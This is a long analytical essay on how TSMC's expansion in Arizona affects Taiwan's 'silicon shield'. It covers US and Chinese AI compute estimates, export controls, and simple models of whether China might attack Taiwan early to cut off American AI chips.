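For now, an AI processor die made in Phoenix has to be flown to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Electronics360 had reported that two such plants would open by 2028. TSMC's announcement on 4 December did not specify which chips the plants would package or when, according to GeekRadar.

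Amkor, an American packaging company that has agreed to work with TSMC, is building its own plant in Arizona and plans to start production in early 2028. Large-scale packaging of AI chips there therefore looks unlikely before 2028, and 2029 is a safer guess. Until then, a war over Taiwan would leave Arizona without enough packaging capacity to turn its AI dies into working processors.

### The demand for half

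In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview that he had proposed a "50-50" split to Taiwan, in which Taiwan and the United States would each make half the chips America needs. He argued that the split would help Taiwan's security, because he doubted the United States could defend the island while depending on it for chips. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led its trade negotiators, replied that her team had not discussed such a split and would not agree to one.

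TSMC's plans would leave Arizona with well under half of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. If Arizona ends up with 30 percent and Taiwan keeps the other 70, an even split would require either about 11 more Arizona fabs of the same size or Taiwan giving up capacity it is now building.

The two sides settled on something looser in January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the agreement provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese chip companies and other businesses, and $250 billion of "additional Taiwan investment" in the rest of the chip supply chain. The second sum consists of credit guarantees, which are promises by Taiwan's government to repay lenders if a company investing in America cannot, so adding the two to get $500 billion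 is misleading. The department credits the agreement for TSMC's July pledge, which equals 40 percent of the direct investment figure.

In return, Washington agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. It also offered relief from separate tariffs on chips. A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States could import chips free of those tariffs, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards.

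These multiples imply a target for domestic production. A company that makes one wafer in America for every 1.5 it imports makes 40 percent of its American supply there, and Lutnick said at the time that he wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng called that goal impossible. But the formula suits TSMC in one respect, because each fab it builds in Arizona lets it ship more from Taiwan without paying the tariff.

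### Taiwan's rule on its newest processes

Taiwan's government can block a company from taking key technology abroad. In late 2025 officials described their chip policy as "N-2", meaning that overseas fabs must be at least two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan. After TSMC announced its July expansion, Focus Taiwan reported that the cabinet had said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, a promise that leaves more room for bargaining than a ban does.

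How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to make both N2 and A16 in its third Arizona fab by the end of the decade. Taiwan should be making A14, the next full generation, from 2028. If A16 counts as a separate generation, N2 will then be two behind and can go to Arizona, but A16 will be only one behind and can't. If A16 counts as part of the N2 family, both will be only one behind and neither can go. The government could allow both by treating the improved versions of A14 due in 2029 as another generation. Officials who want to approve an Arizona project will probably find a way of counting that permits it.

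TSMC's Arizona production has lagged Taiwan's by more than the rule seems to require. N3 production began in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and will reach Arizona almost five years later. N2 entered volume production in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025 and should reach Arizona about four years later. If A14 follows the same pattern, Arizona will have it in 2032 or 2033. AMD says it plans to use A14 there, but neither AMD nor TSMC has given a date.

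TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a practical reason for the delay. Wei said the company gives its newest process priority for land in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research while output is rising. The engineers who designed the process need to be near the fab to fix problems. This need protects Taiwan's lead better than the export rule does, because Washington could pressure Taipei into changing the rule but could not quickly move thousands of researchers. TSMC's planned research centre in Phoenix might reduce the need for Taiwan-based researchers over time if it develops new processes rather than mainly supporting the local fabs.

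### Would America care less?

The fear that building fabs in the United States weakens Taiwan's protection follows from the silicon shield argument. If Americans would defend the island to protect their chip supply, a second supply at home gives them less reason to. Vivek Ramaswamy applied this reasoning in 2023 while seeking the Republican presidential nomination. He promised to defend Taiwan until the United States achieved "semiconductor independence", which he expected by 2028, and said the commitment would change after that. He lost, and no president has adopted his policy, but he showed that an American politician could openly tie the length of a security commitment to chip supply.

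The attack model gives a sense of scale. In the earlier example, the chance of American intervention was 60 percent with full dependence on Taiwan's chips and 40 percent if chips played no part. Let s be the share of America's leading-edge chips that comes from Taiwan, and suppose the chance falls in proportion as s falls:

q = 0.4 + 0.2s

China's chance of winning is then 0.6 − 0.1s, and an attack is worth

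100 × (0.6 − 0.1s) − 45 − 10 = 5 − 10s

With full dependence, the result is −5. If Taiwan's share falls to 90 percent, which is about what Arizona might achieve by 2030, the result rises only to −4. At 70 percent it is −2, and at Lutnick's 50 percent it is zero. In this example, TSMC's actual plans weaken Taiwan's protection, but the American demand that Taipei refused would have removed it.

The weakest assumption is that each lost percentage point matters equally. Weapons need far fewer advanced chips than data centres do. A president who worried mainly about the armed forces might therefore feel safe once one or two Arizona fabs could supply them, but one who worried about the AI industry would still want Taiwan's output long after 2030.

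Lutnick's argument is sensible on one point, which is that depending less on Taiwan's chips could even make Washington more willing to fight for the island. A country that would run short of chips within weeks of a war has a reason to stay out of it, and China could try to exploit this by threatening to stop the fabs if American forces intervened. Chips made in Arizona would weaken that threat. But the effect is probably small for now, because TSMC's Arizona fabs make only a few percent of its advanced chips and still rely on Taiwan to package many of them.

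### Could the investment buy protection?

Supporters of relocation, including the sociologist Wu Jieh-min with his "Silicon Shield 2.0", hope that factories abroad will give other countries a larger stake in Taiwan. In the United States, a president deciding whether to help Taiwan would hear from workers and executives with an interest in TSMC's Phoenix campus. TSMC expects the campus to create 18,000 jobs at the company and 40,000 in construction, in a state that is closely contested in presidential elections. The chief executives of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm attended the December groundbreaking, along with Apple's chairman, Tim Cook.

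It is less clear what they would ask for. Their factories and jobs are in Arizona and would still be there if Taiwan fell. The American government would surely try to keep the fabs running, perhaps under new owners. The investment gives Americans a stake in Taiwan only to the extent that the Phoenix fabs rely on Taiwan for packaging, experienced engineers and the next generation of processes.

That need should shrink if the programme succeeds. TSMC aims to build an "independent" group of fabs, according to a transcript on SemiWiki. Once the Arizona site has packaging, it could probably keep running its existing processes for years without Taiwan, provided that ASML and the other toolmakers supplied it. It would have much more trouble developing the next process, which takes TSMC five to seven years even with its whole organisation intact. Losing Taiwan's research would therefore do serious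 long-term damage to American chipmaking, but such slow damage is a weak reason to send warships in the first week of a crisis.

There has also been little evidence since 2025 that investing in the United States protects Taiwan much. TSMC pledged $100 billion in March 2025, but Washington still put a 20 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods that August, and Lutnick asked for half of the chip supply in September. The January 2026 agreement lowered the tariff, which was the clearest benefit Taiwan got from TSMC's investment, but Trump kept holding back weapons for Taiwan even after TSMC pledged another $100 billion in July. Trump may have had other reasons for delaying the arms, and he might have treated Taiwan worse without the investment.

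### Most of the industry is staying

Both sides may exaggerate. Alongside its 13 new fabs in Taiwan, TSMC plans only five or six abroad over the next few years, according to Wallstreetcn. It expects yearly capacity for the N2 family, all of which is produced in Taiwan, to more than double in 2027. In October it added another N3 fab in the southern city of Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028.

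Cost also favours production in Taiwan. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026. The reduction should grow to 3 or 4 points as more American fabs start up. With a margin of about 66 percent, TSMC can easily afford this, but it has no commercial reason to expand overseas faster than its customers and Washington require.

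The main weakness of this view is that TSMC keeps expanding its plans for Arizona. Its commitment there is now 22 times what it announced in 2020, so anyone who had judged the effect of relocation from the 2020 plan would have been badly wrong. In 2026, after earlier delays, the company twice brought forward the date for N3 production. TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, though Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any such plant.

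Fabs take years to build, so the next few years are easier to predict than the next fifteen. A fab that TSMC pledges in 2027 cannot produce many chips before 2030. Until then, Taiwan will almost certainly make about nine-tenths of the company's most advanced chips, and moving production to the United States can have only a limited effect on how much America needs them.

### Would China rather attack early?

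Relocation might also tempt China to act before Arizona can replace much of Taiwan's output. The Chinese economist Chen Wenling came close to saying this in 2022 when she complained about TSMC's American fabs. By this reasoning, the most dangerous years are those before the N2 fab and the packaging plants open.

But if relocation makes Americans less willing to defend Taiwan, it gives China a reason to wait. An attack in 2027 would threaten almost all of America's leading-edge chips, so the United States would be unusually determined to defend Taiwan. By the late 2030s, it might have less at stake. A Chinese planner who believed Ramaswamy's 2023 promise would have waited until 2029.

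An early attack makes sense only if China wants to deprive the United States of chips, and wants it badly. Let C be the value to China of cutting off all of America's leading-edge supply, and suppose that stopping Taiwan's fabs achieves this in proportion to Taiwan's share. The formula becomes

5 − 10s + C × s

| Taiwan's share of America's leading-edge chips | C = 0 | C = 6 | C = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
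| 100% | −5 | +1 | +10 |
| 90% | −4 | +1.4 | +9.5 |
| 70% | −2 | +2.2 | +8.5 |
| 50% | 0 | +3 | +7.5 |

In the first two columns, the value of attacking rises as production moves to America, so China does better by waiting. In the last column it falls, so China does better by attacking early. The change comes at C = 10, which equals the expected harm to China from the extra risk of American intervention when dependence is complete. The early-attack argument therefore holds only if Beijing cares more about crippling American computing than about facing the American armed forces.

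The hope of capturing Taiwan's fabs might give China some added reason to attack early, since each manufacturing process that reaches Arizona becomes less exclusive to Taiwan. But the newest production lines will stay in Taiwan before 2030, so its fabs will lose little of their value to China in that time.

China's progress in chipmaking is another reason for it to be patient. Its chip industry is growing quickly, so it would probably lose fewer chips in a war in 2032 than in 2027. The possible window also has no clear end date. TSMC has changed the date for N3 in Arizona at least three times, and it has given only "by the end of the decade" for N2. A government would take a huge risk by timing an invasion to a construction schedule that can slip by a year or more. The state of the Chinese navy, Taiwan's stock of anti-ship missiles and the views of the American president would surely matter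 more.

A leader who expected a long struggle over AI could still give C a very high value, and would then see delay as harmful. Under most other motives, relocation gives China a reason to wait.

### What to expect between 2027 and 2032

The rival views make different predictions, though only some of them are easy to test.

| View | 2027–2029 | 2030–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation weakens protection | American leaders start citing home production as a reason to do less for Taiwan | Support weakens further as N2 output and packaging grow in Arizona |
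| Investment strengthens ties | Arms deliveries and trade terms improve as TSMC spends more | TSMC's American customers lobby for Taiwan in any crisis |
| It makes little difference | New fabs open without any visible change in policy | Taiwan still makes most of the newest chips, and policy follows the president and the military balance |
| China would rather attack early | Danger peaks before N2 and packaging reach Arizona | Danger falls as Arizona's output grows |

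The view that relocation makes little difference fits the production figures best until about 2030. After that, the fear that it weakens Taiwan's protection becomes harder to dismiss. If Arizona is on track for 30 percent of the newest capacity, can package its own AI chips and has a working research centre, an American president could plausibly tell voters that the country would withstand the loss of Taiwan. The hope that relocation will strengthen ties needs better evidence, and the release of the delayed weapons would be a start.

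Taiwan elects a president in January 2028 and the United States in November of that year, so a new American administration will take office at about the time the Arizona packaging plants may be opening. If American policy towards Taiwan changes in 2029, it will be hard to tell whether the elections or the plants caused the change.

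## Who would lose more AI computing power, the United States or China?

A war that stopped Taiwan's fabs would cut off nearly all new AI chips for American companies and some for Chinese companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that an invasion would set back Western AI "much more" than Chinese AI. It adds that an invasion could reverse the West's lead in AI chips and give China "a decisive advantage in AI capabilities". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

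Their support for this is thin. They write that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises domestic fabs, provides in total, and that many other countries depend on Taiwan. They don't say how many AI chips either side already has, which matters a great deal because the chips in American data centres would keep working after the fabs stopped.

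### Losing more and still leading

A country's computing power is a stock of installed chips, and each year's new chips are a flow that adds to it. If S is the stock at the start, F the yearly additions and h the share of additions that comes from Taiwan, then after t years without Taiwanese supply the country has

S + F × (1 − h) × t

Suppose side A has 100 units of computing power, adds 100 a year and gets 95 percent of its additions from Taiwan. Side B has 15 units, adds 10 a year and gets 30 percent of its additions from Taiwan.

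| | Side A | Side B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 |
| After two normal years | 300 | 35 | 8.6 to 1 |
| After two years without Taiwanese chips | 110 | 29 | 3.8 to 1 |

A ends up with 63 percent less than it would have had, and B with 17 percent less, but A still has almost four times as much as B. B gains only two units a year on A, so at these rates it would need more than 42 years to catch up. Hendrycks and his co-authors could therefore be right that the West would lose much more but wrong that China would take the lead.

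### What the United States has

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of AI compute. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's rating as the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the H100's number. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how fast a model runs.

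Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of them were running, because data centres need time to install new hardware. The total had tripled in a year, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chipmakers would sell about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. The 33 million figure looks reasonable, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million in 2026, and Google's custom chips reached 2 million in the third quarter.

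Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That share would give the United States about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including some 24 million added during the year. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure is close to the 72 percent only by coincidence, because it counts chips by owner rather than location and these companies have data centres abroad.

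Nearly all of the AI computing power that the United States adds depends on Taiwan. Chmura, an American economics consultancy, puts Taiwan's share of US imports of graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, at 94 percent as of January 2026. That figure excludes dies made in Arizona, which for now still go to Taiwan for packaging, and it can miss Taiwanese processors that arrive inside servers assembled in Mexico. US dependence on Taiwan is therefore probably at least 95 percent.

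### What China makes for itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, should produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Memory supply currently limits Huawei's production, and how much of it China could repeat without foreign help depends on where the memory comes from.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
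|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

An Ascend 950 has about half the computing speed of an H100, so the 950s account for roughly 535,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. The other 345,000, almost 40 percent, come from the 910C. A teardown of that chip found memory from South Korea and processor dies from TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from making them for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for "lacking basic due diligence".

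Some of China's recent "domestic" output therefore used dies that had arrived earlier from Taiwan. China would keep those dies in a war, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. The same is true of the more than 10 million foreign memory stacks that Chinese companies bought before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024.

The Chinese foundry SMIC now makes most of Huawei's dies. Because of SMIC's yields, the Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. SMIC does not publish its defect rate. If it leaves 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, then by the yield formula given earlier, 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones.

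Even so, SMIC can probably make far more dies than Huawei has memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies, enough for 31 finished processors if 45 percent of the dies work. At that yield, Huawei's Ascend 950s for the year would need about 35,000 wafers, or less than three weeks of SMIC's advanced capacity. At a yield of 20 percent, they would need between five and six weeks. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips on these lines, but memory would still run out first.

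CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly and should be starting about 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce almost a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some parts of running a trained model, the figure would be 3.2 percent.

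Software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It is trying again on a larger scale. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could partially open in late 2027 or early 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that efficiency, a full gigawatt of such equipment would provide just under half a million H100-equivalents, less than half of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has.

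### What China gets from Nvidia

Every Nvidia chip in China also counts as Taiwanese supply, whether it arrived legally or not. Through 2025, smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total. Trade statistics suggest that Malaysia was one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports.

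Legal sales depend on American rules, which changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. By the autumn of 2026 they came to roughly this:

| What a Chinese company wants | American rule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips | Barred |
| Nvidia's older H200 | Allowed under licence, with conditions |
| AI processors made to its own design at TSMC | Barred above a performance limit |
| Separate HBM for AI chips | Restricted since December 2024 |
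| The most advanced chipmaking machines | Barred, with Dutch and Japanese rules covering many of the same tools |
| Rented chips in a data centre outside China | Generally allowed, with checks on the customer and the use |

The H200, which Washington approved for sale to China in January, is the largest opening in US export controls. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that a licence requires evidence that the exports will not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. With TSMC's packaging capacity as tight as it was in July, a strict official could refuse almost any application on that ground.

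Beijing has been reluctant too, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported in the spring that H200 shipments had stalled and that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. Legal purchases therefore seem to have added little to China's computing power so far, though nobody has published a count.

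H200 sales could add a lot to China's AI computing power. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China's own yearly chip output until 2028 or 2029. If that many arrived in one year, Taiwan's share of the computing power China added would rise to about three-quarters.

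Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits chips to the company that owns them, so China's total excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad, in Malaysia for example. Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese developers rent, but in a war they could lose it within hours if Washington ordered American cloud companies to close their accounts. China would then lose access to these existing chips as well as to new ones.

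### The calculation with real estimates

China will probably have about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If it held 10 percent of the world's 53 million, it would have 5.3 million, but adding up its chips by source gives about 3.9 million. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, if 660,000 smuggled ones were a third of its total. Huawei added 0.9 million in 2026, and other Chinese designers and Nvidia supplied an unknown amount, perhaps a million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that figures for Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds because they include only verified systems, so the estimate of 4 million is more likely to be too low than too high.

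Suppose the cut-off begins on 1 January 2027 and the United States keeps 5 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have added. Without the cut-off, Nvidia's output should roughly double each year, to almost 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If all American additions grew at that pace, they would be about 50 million in 2027 and 105 million in 2028. China's own industry might make 1 million in 2027 and 2 million in 2028, allowing for other Chinese designers and for chips with slower memory. Chinese buyers might also get a million a year from Nvidia, so Taiwan would supply 40 percent of China's additions over the two years.

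| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 38 | 4 | 9.5 to 1 |
| End of 2028, normal supply | 193 | 9 | 21 to 1 |
| End of 2028, no Taiwanese supply | 46 | 7 | 6.6 to 1 |

In a two-year cut-off, the United States would lose 147 million H100-equivalents, or 76 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, while China would lose 2 million, or 22 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues are clearly right that the damage to American AI would be greater, but the United States would still have more than six times as much computing power as China.

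The least certain inputs matter less than they might seem to. If American additions would have stayed at 24 million a year without the cut-off, the United States would lose far less but still end with about 40 million, because the cut-off removes nearly all the growth either way. Doubling China's starting stock to 8 million would reduce the American lead to 4.2 to 1.

American AI companies could also keep growing for a while by taking over chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to recommend posts and advertisements or to serve smaller customers. That remaining share is shrinking because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole.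 About 11 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2026 would also still be uninstalled worldwide when the war began.

Across the whole economy, however, China is more exposed than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks, using tables that trace how each industry's output feeds into others. Bloomberg Economics' forecasts for a blockade imply almost the same ratio. China makes more of the world's phones, cars and appliances, which need many kinds of Taiwanese chips. China could therefore gain on the United States in AI while its economy suffered much more.

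### How long the cut-off lasts

A stoppage of a few months would mostly delay American plans. A stoppage of many years could eventually put China ahead, because its own production would keep growing. In a scenario that is deliberately optimistic about Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If China made 5 million in 2029 and 15 million in each of the next two years, it would have 27 million at the end of 2030 and 42 million at the end of 2031. The United States would have 38 million if it had added none since 2026.

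So if every assumption favours China, the reversal that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could happen in the fifth year. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* makes a more careful version of their argument, warning that the United States would become much more vulnerable if China escaped its dependence on Taiwan significantly faster than America did. That is a reasonable worry about the 2030s, and the current figures don't contradict it.

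Chips also wear out, which matters more the longer the cut-off lasts. If 10 percent of all chips failed each year, the American lead after two years would be 6.2 to 1 instead of 6.6 to 1. If a quarter failed each year, it would be 5.7 to 1. Losses that high are unlikely so soon, because more than 60 percent of the stock at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old and owners would have a strong reason to keep old machines running. Spare parts could be hard to get, since many server components also come from Taiwan.

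### Arizona's missing step

TSMC's Arizona fab could contribute much more to American AI than one would expect from its 3 to 5 percent share of the company's advanced revenue, because AI chips require relatively few wafers. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 contain about 12 million large dies. If each wafer holds 65 of these dies and spare circuits let 45 of them work, Nvidia needs roughly 22,000 wafers a month. The first Arizona fab probably makes 20,000 to 30,000 a month.

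If that fab dropped its phone chips and made only AI processors, it could therefore produce dies for about as many chips as Nvidia sells now. The dies would be for Blackwell processors rather than the newer Rubin ones, which need N3. But they would still need packaging in Taiwan, so in 2027 most would end up in storage.

The result therefore depends heavily on when the war starts. Before American packaging plants open, the assumption that the United States would keep 5 percent of its additions is about right. After they open, its additions would be limited by the plants' capacity and by whether South Korean memory can still cross the Pacific. If the plants could finish 6 million H100-equivalents a year, a quarter of the American additions in 2026, they would add 30 million over five years. The United States would then have 68 million, while China, on the optimistic figures, would have 42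 million.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that countries build advanced AI chip fabs on their own territory. By these numbers, the United States would get more protection from a large packaging plant than from another fab, at least for the next few years.

### Better algorithms

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power. If these improvements spread to both countries, they don't change the ratio between the two, but they make a halt in new chips less damaging. For example, if efficiency tripled every year, after two years 38 million H100-equivalents would do as much as 342 million do today. American AI would keep improving through a two-year cut-off, but more slowly than its developers had planned.

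China could offset a 6.6 to 1 disadvantage in computing power only if its methods became 6.6 times as efficient as American ones and American companies failed to copy them. The shortage of chips gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to use them efficiently, but many of these engineers publish their models and methods, which American companies can then copy. The United States also has the advantage in finding new methods by experiment, because it has more chips to run experiments on.

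Copying AI models could help China more. Hendrycks and colleagues think American companies cannot realistically protect their models from theft by a rival superpower. If China stole a leading model, it would not need the computing power to train one. It would still need chips to run the model, and with a sixth of the American supply, it could run far fewer copies than the United States could.

Counting in H100-equivalents may also understate what the United States would lose. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections. American companies would be left with the hardware they had when supply from Taiwan stopped, while Chinese companies would have weaker hardware that was still improving.

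### Would Chinese fabs keep running?

The calculation so far assumes that China's chip industry would keep growing undisturbed through a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Chinese production would suffer less than Taiwanese production, because Chinese production would be hard to cut off without bombing the fabs. That is probably right about the first months, since SMIC's fabs are on the mainland and a naval blockade would not quickly cut off their power and water.

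Over two years the assumption looks much weaker. SMIC and CXMT still rely on imported chemicals and on Dutch, Japanese and American machines that need spare parts. Peacetime controls block the best machines but allow many other supplies, and a war would probably end most of that trade. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already blames the equipment controls for Huawei's inability to make AI chips at scale. China has been stockpiling supplies and finding local suppliers, so its fabs might lose output gradually.

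If China made half as many AI chips over the two years as in the main estimate, it would end with 5.5 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead would be 8.4 to 1, not far below where it started. If China's fabs stopped, it would still have its original 4 million, but the United States would have 46 million and be further ahead than when the war began.

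## Could unequal exposure push an AI rival to act first?

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the United States would lose far more AI computing power than China, though it would probably still have more left. Some analysts fear that China might attack Taiwan to cause that loss. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, of the Washington research centres CSIS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe this motive in detail in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025).

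### From falling behind to attacking

The argument starts from a belief, common in Washington, that the country with the best AI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other get there first. The belief is often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

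Better AI needs more advanced chips, and America's lead in computing power grows each year that Taiwan's fabs run normally. If China's leaders decided they could not catch up in time, they might try to slow America down, much as Washington has tried to slow China. Taking Taiwan could do this and also achieve unification. China would also have a reason to act before America became much less dependent on Taiwan, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think is unlikely to happen before 2030.

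They add that the Communist Party congress in late 2027, which may be Xi Jinping's last as leader, falls close to his deadline for military readiness and to the 2028 elections in Taiwan and the United States. But they expect politics to influence Beijing more than AI does, and they do not predict an attack.

Political scientists call a war of this kind preventive. A government starts it because it expects to be weaker later, even if it could live with the present situation. The previous sections' attack model can include this fear. There, C stood for the value to China of cutting off all of America's leading-edge chips. It has three parts:

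C = b × r × D

Here b is Beijing's estimate of the chance that American AI will leave China powerless if nobody interferes, D is the harm to China if that happens, and r is the share of the danger that a cut-off would remove. Suppose D is 200, twice the value the example gives to taking Taiwan, and r is 25 percent. While America depends fully on Taiwan, an attack is worth C − 5.

| Beijing's estimate of the danger (b) | C | Value of attacking now |
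|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | +5 |
| 30% | 15 | +10 |

In the earlier example, China did better by waiting for American dependence to fall unless C was above 10. With these invented numbers, Beijing would prefer to attack early only if it put the danger above 20 percent. The formula ignores the chance that the danger arrives while China waits, and including it would lower that threshold. But if a cut-off removed only 5 percent of the danger, even a leader who put it at 30 percent would lose by attacking.

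### Would a cut-off slow American AI in time?

By the previous section's estimates, two years without Taiwanese chips would leave the United States with 46 million H100-equivalents, a level it would otherwise have passed within about two months. Its hardware would therefore be about 22 months behind schedule.

The delay to AI itself would probably be shorter, because developers would keep improving their methods. If those improvements tripled the efficiency of their chips every year, American AI at the end of 2028 would be about nine months behind, roughly at the level previously expected for that March. But developers need chips to test new methods, so a shortage would slow those improvements too. The delay would probably be between nine and 22 months.

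Very little of that delay would come at the beginning, while companies were still installing the chips they had just bought. So a cut-off is a poor way to stop an American project that is close to success. China would have to act a year or more earlier, when it would be hardest to know whether the danger was real.

### Precautions that look like preparations

An American government that took this argument seriously would try to make a cut-off less damaging. It could stockpile chips, send forces to the region early or threaten China's own fabs. Beijing might read any of these steps as preparation for an attack.

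Stockpiling finished AI processors is expensive because they sit unused and lose value when the next generation arrives. It would be cheaper to store spare parts, memory, and processor dies made in Arizona until American plants open to package the dies. But a country that expected to fight over Taiwan would store the same things, so a rival could see the stockpiles as preparation for war.

Suppose Beijing sees a 10 percent chance that Washington is planning a confrontation. A government with such a plan would stockpile 90 percent of the time, and a merely cautious one 50 percent of the time. Once Beijing sees the stockpile, its estimate should rise to

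(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

Moving missile units and submarines towards Taiwan would alarm Beijing more, because fewer merely cautious governments would do it. If only 20 percent of such governments would, the estimate rises to 33 percent.

Forces that arrived in time would also make an invasion more likely to fail. In the attack model, each percentage-point drop in China's chance of winning lowers the value of an attack by one, so a ten-point drop would offset a C of 10. The danger of provoking an early attack, which McCallion warns about, is greatest after the forces are announced but before they arrive.

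A threat to destroy China's chip plants would directly weaken its motive to act first, since China would gain no ground if its own fabs stopped too. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* imagines China disabling American fabs with cyberattacks and the United States retaliating against Chinese ones. Perhaps nobody would then be making advanced chips, and the larger American stock could become an advantage. However, bombing the mainland would carry a nuclear risk, and placing missiles within range of Chinese fabs might convince Beijing that Washington meant to destroy its AI industry first.

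### What happened in "Intelligence Rising"

Some evidence about how people behave in such a race comes from the strategy game "Intelligence Rising". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, the teams simultaneously choose their policies and AI research, partly in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

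Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players came from university classes, think tanks, student groups, insurers and AI companies. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Most players were in Europe or North America.

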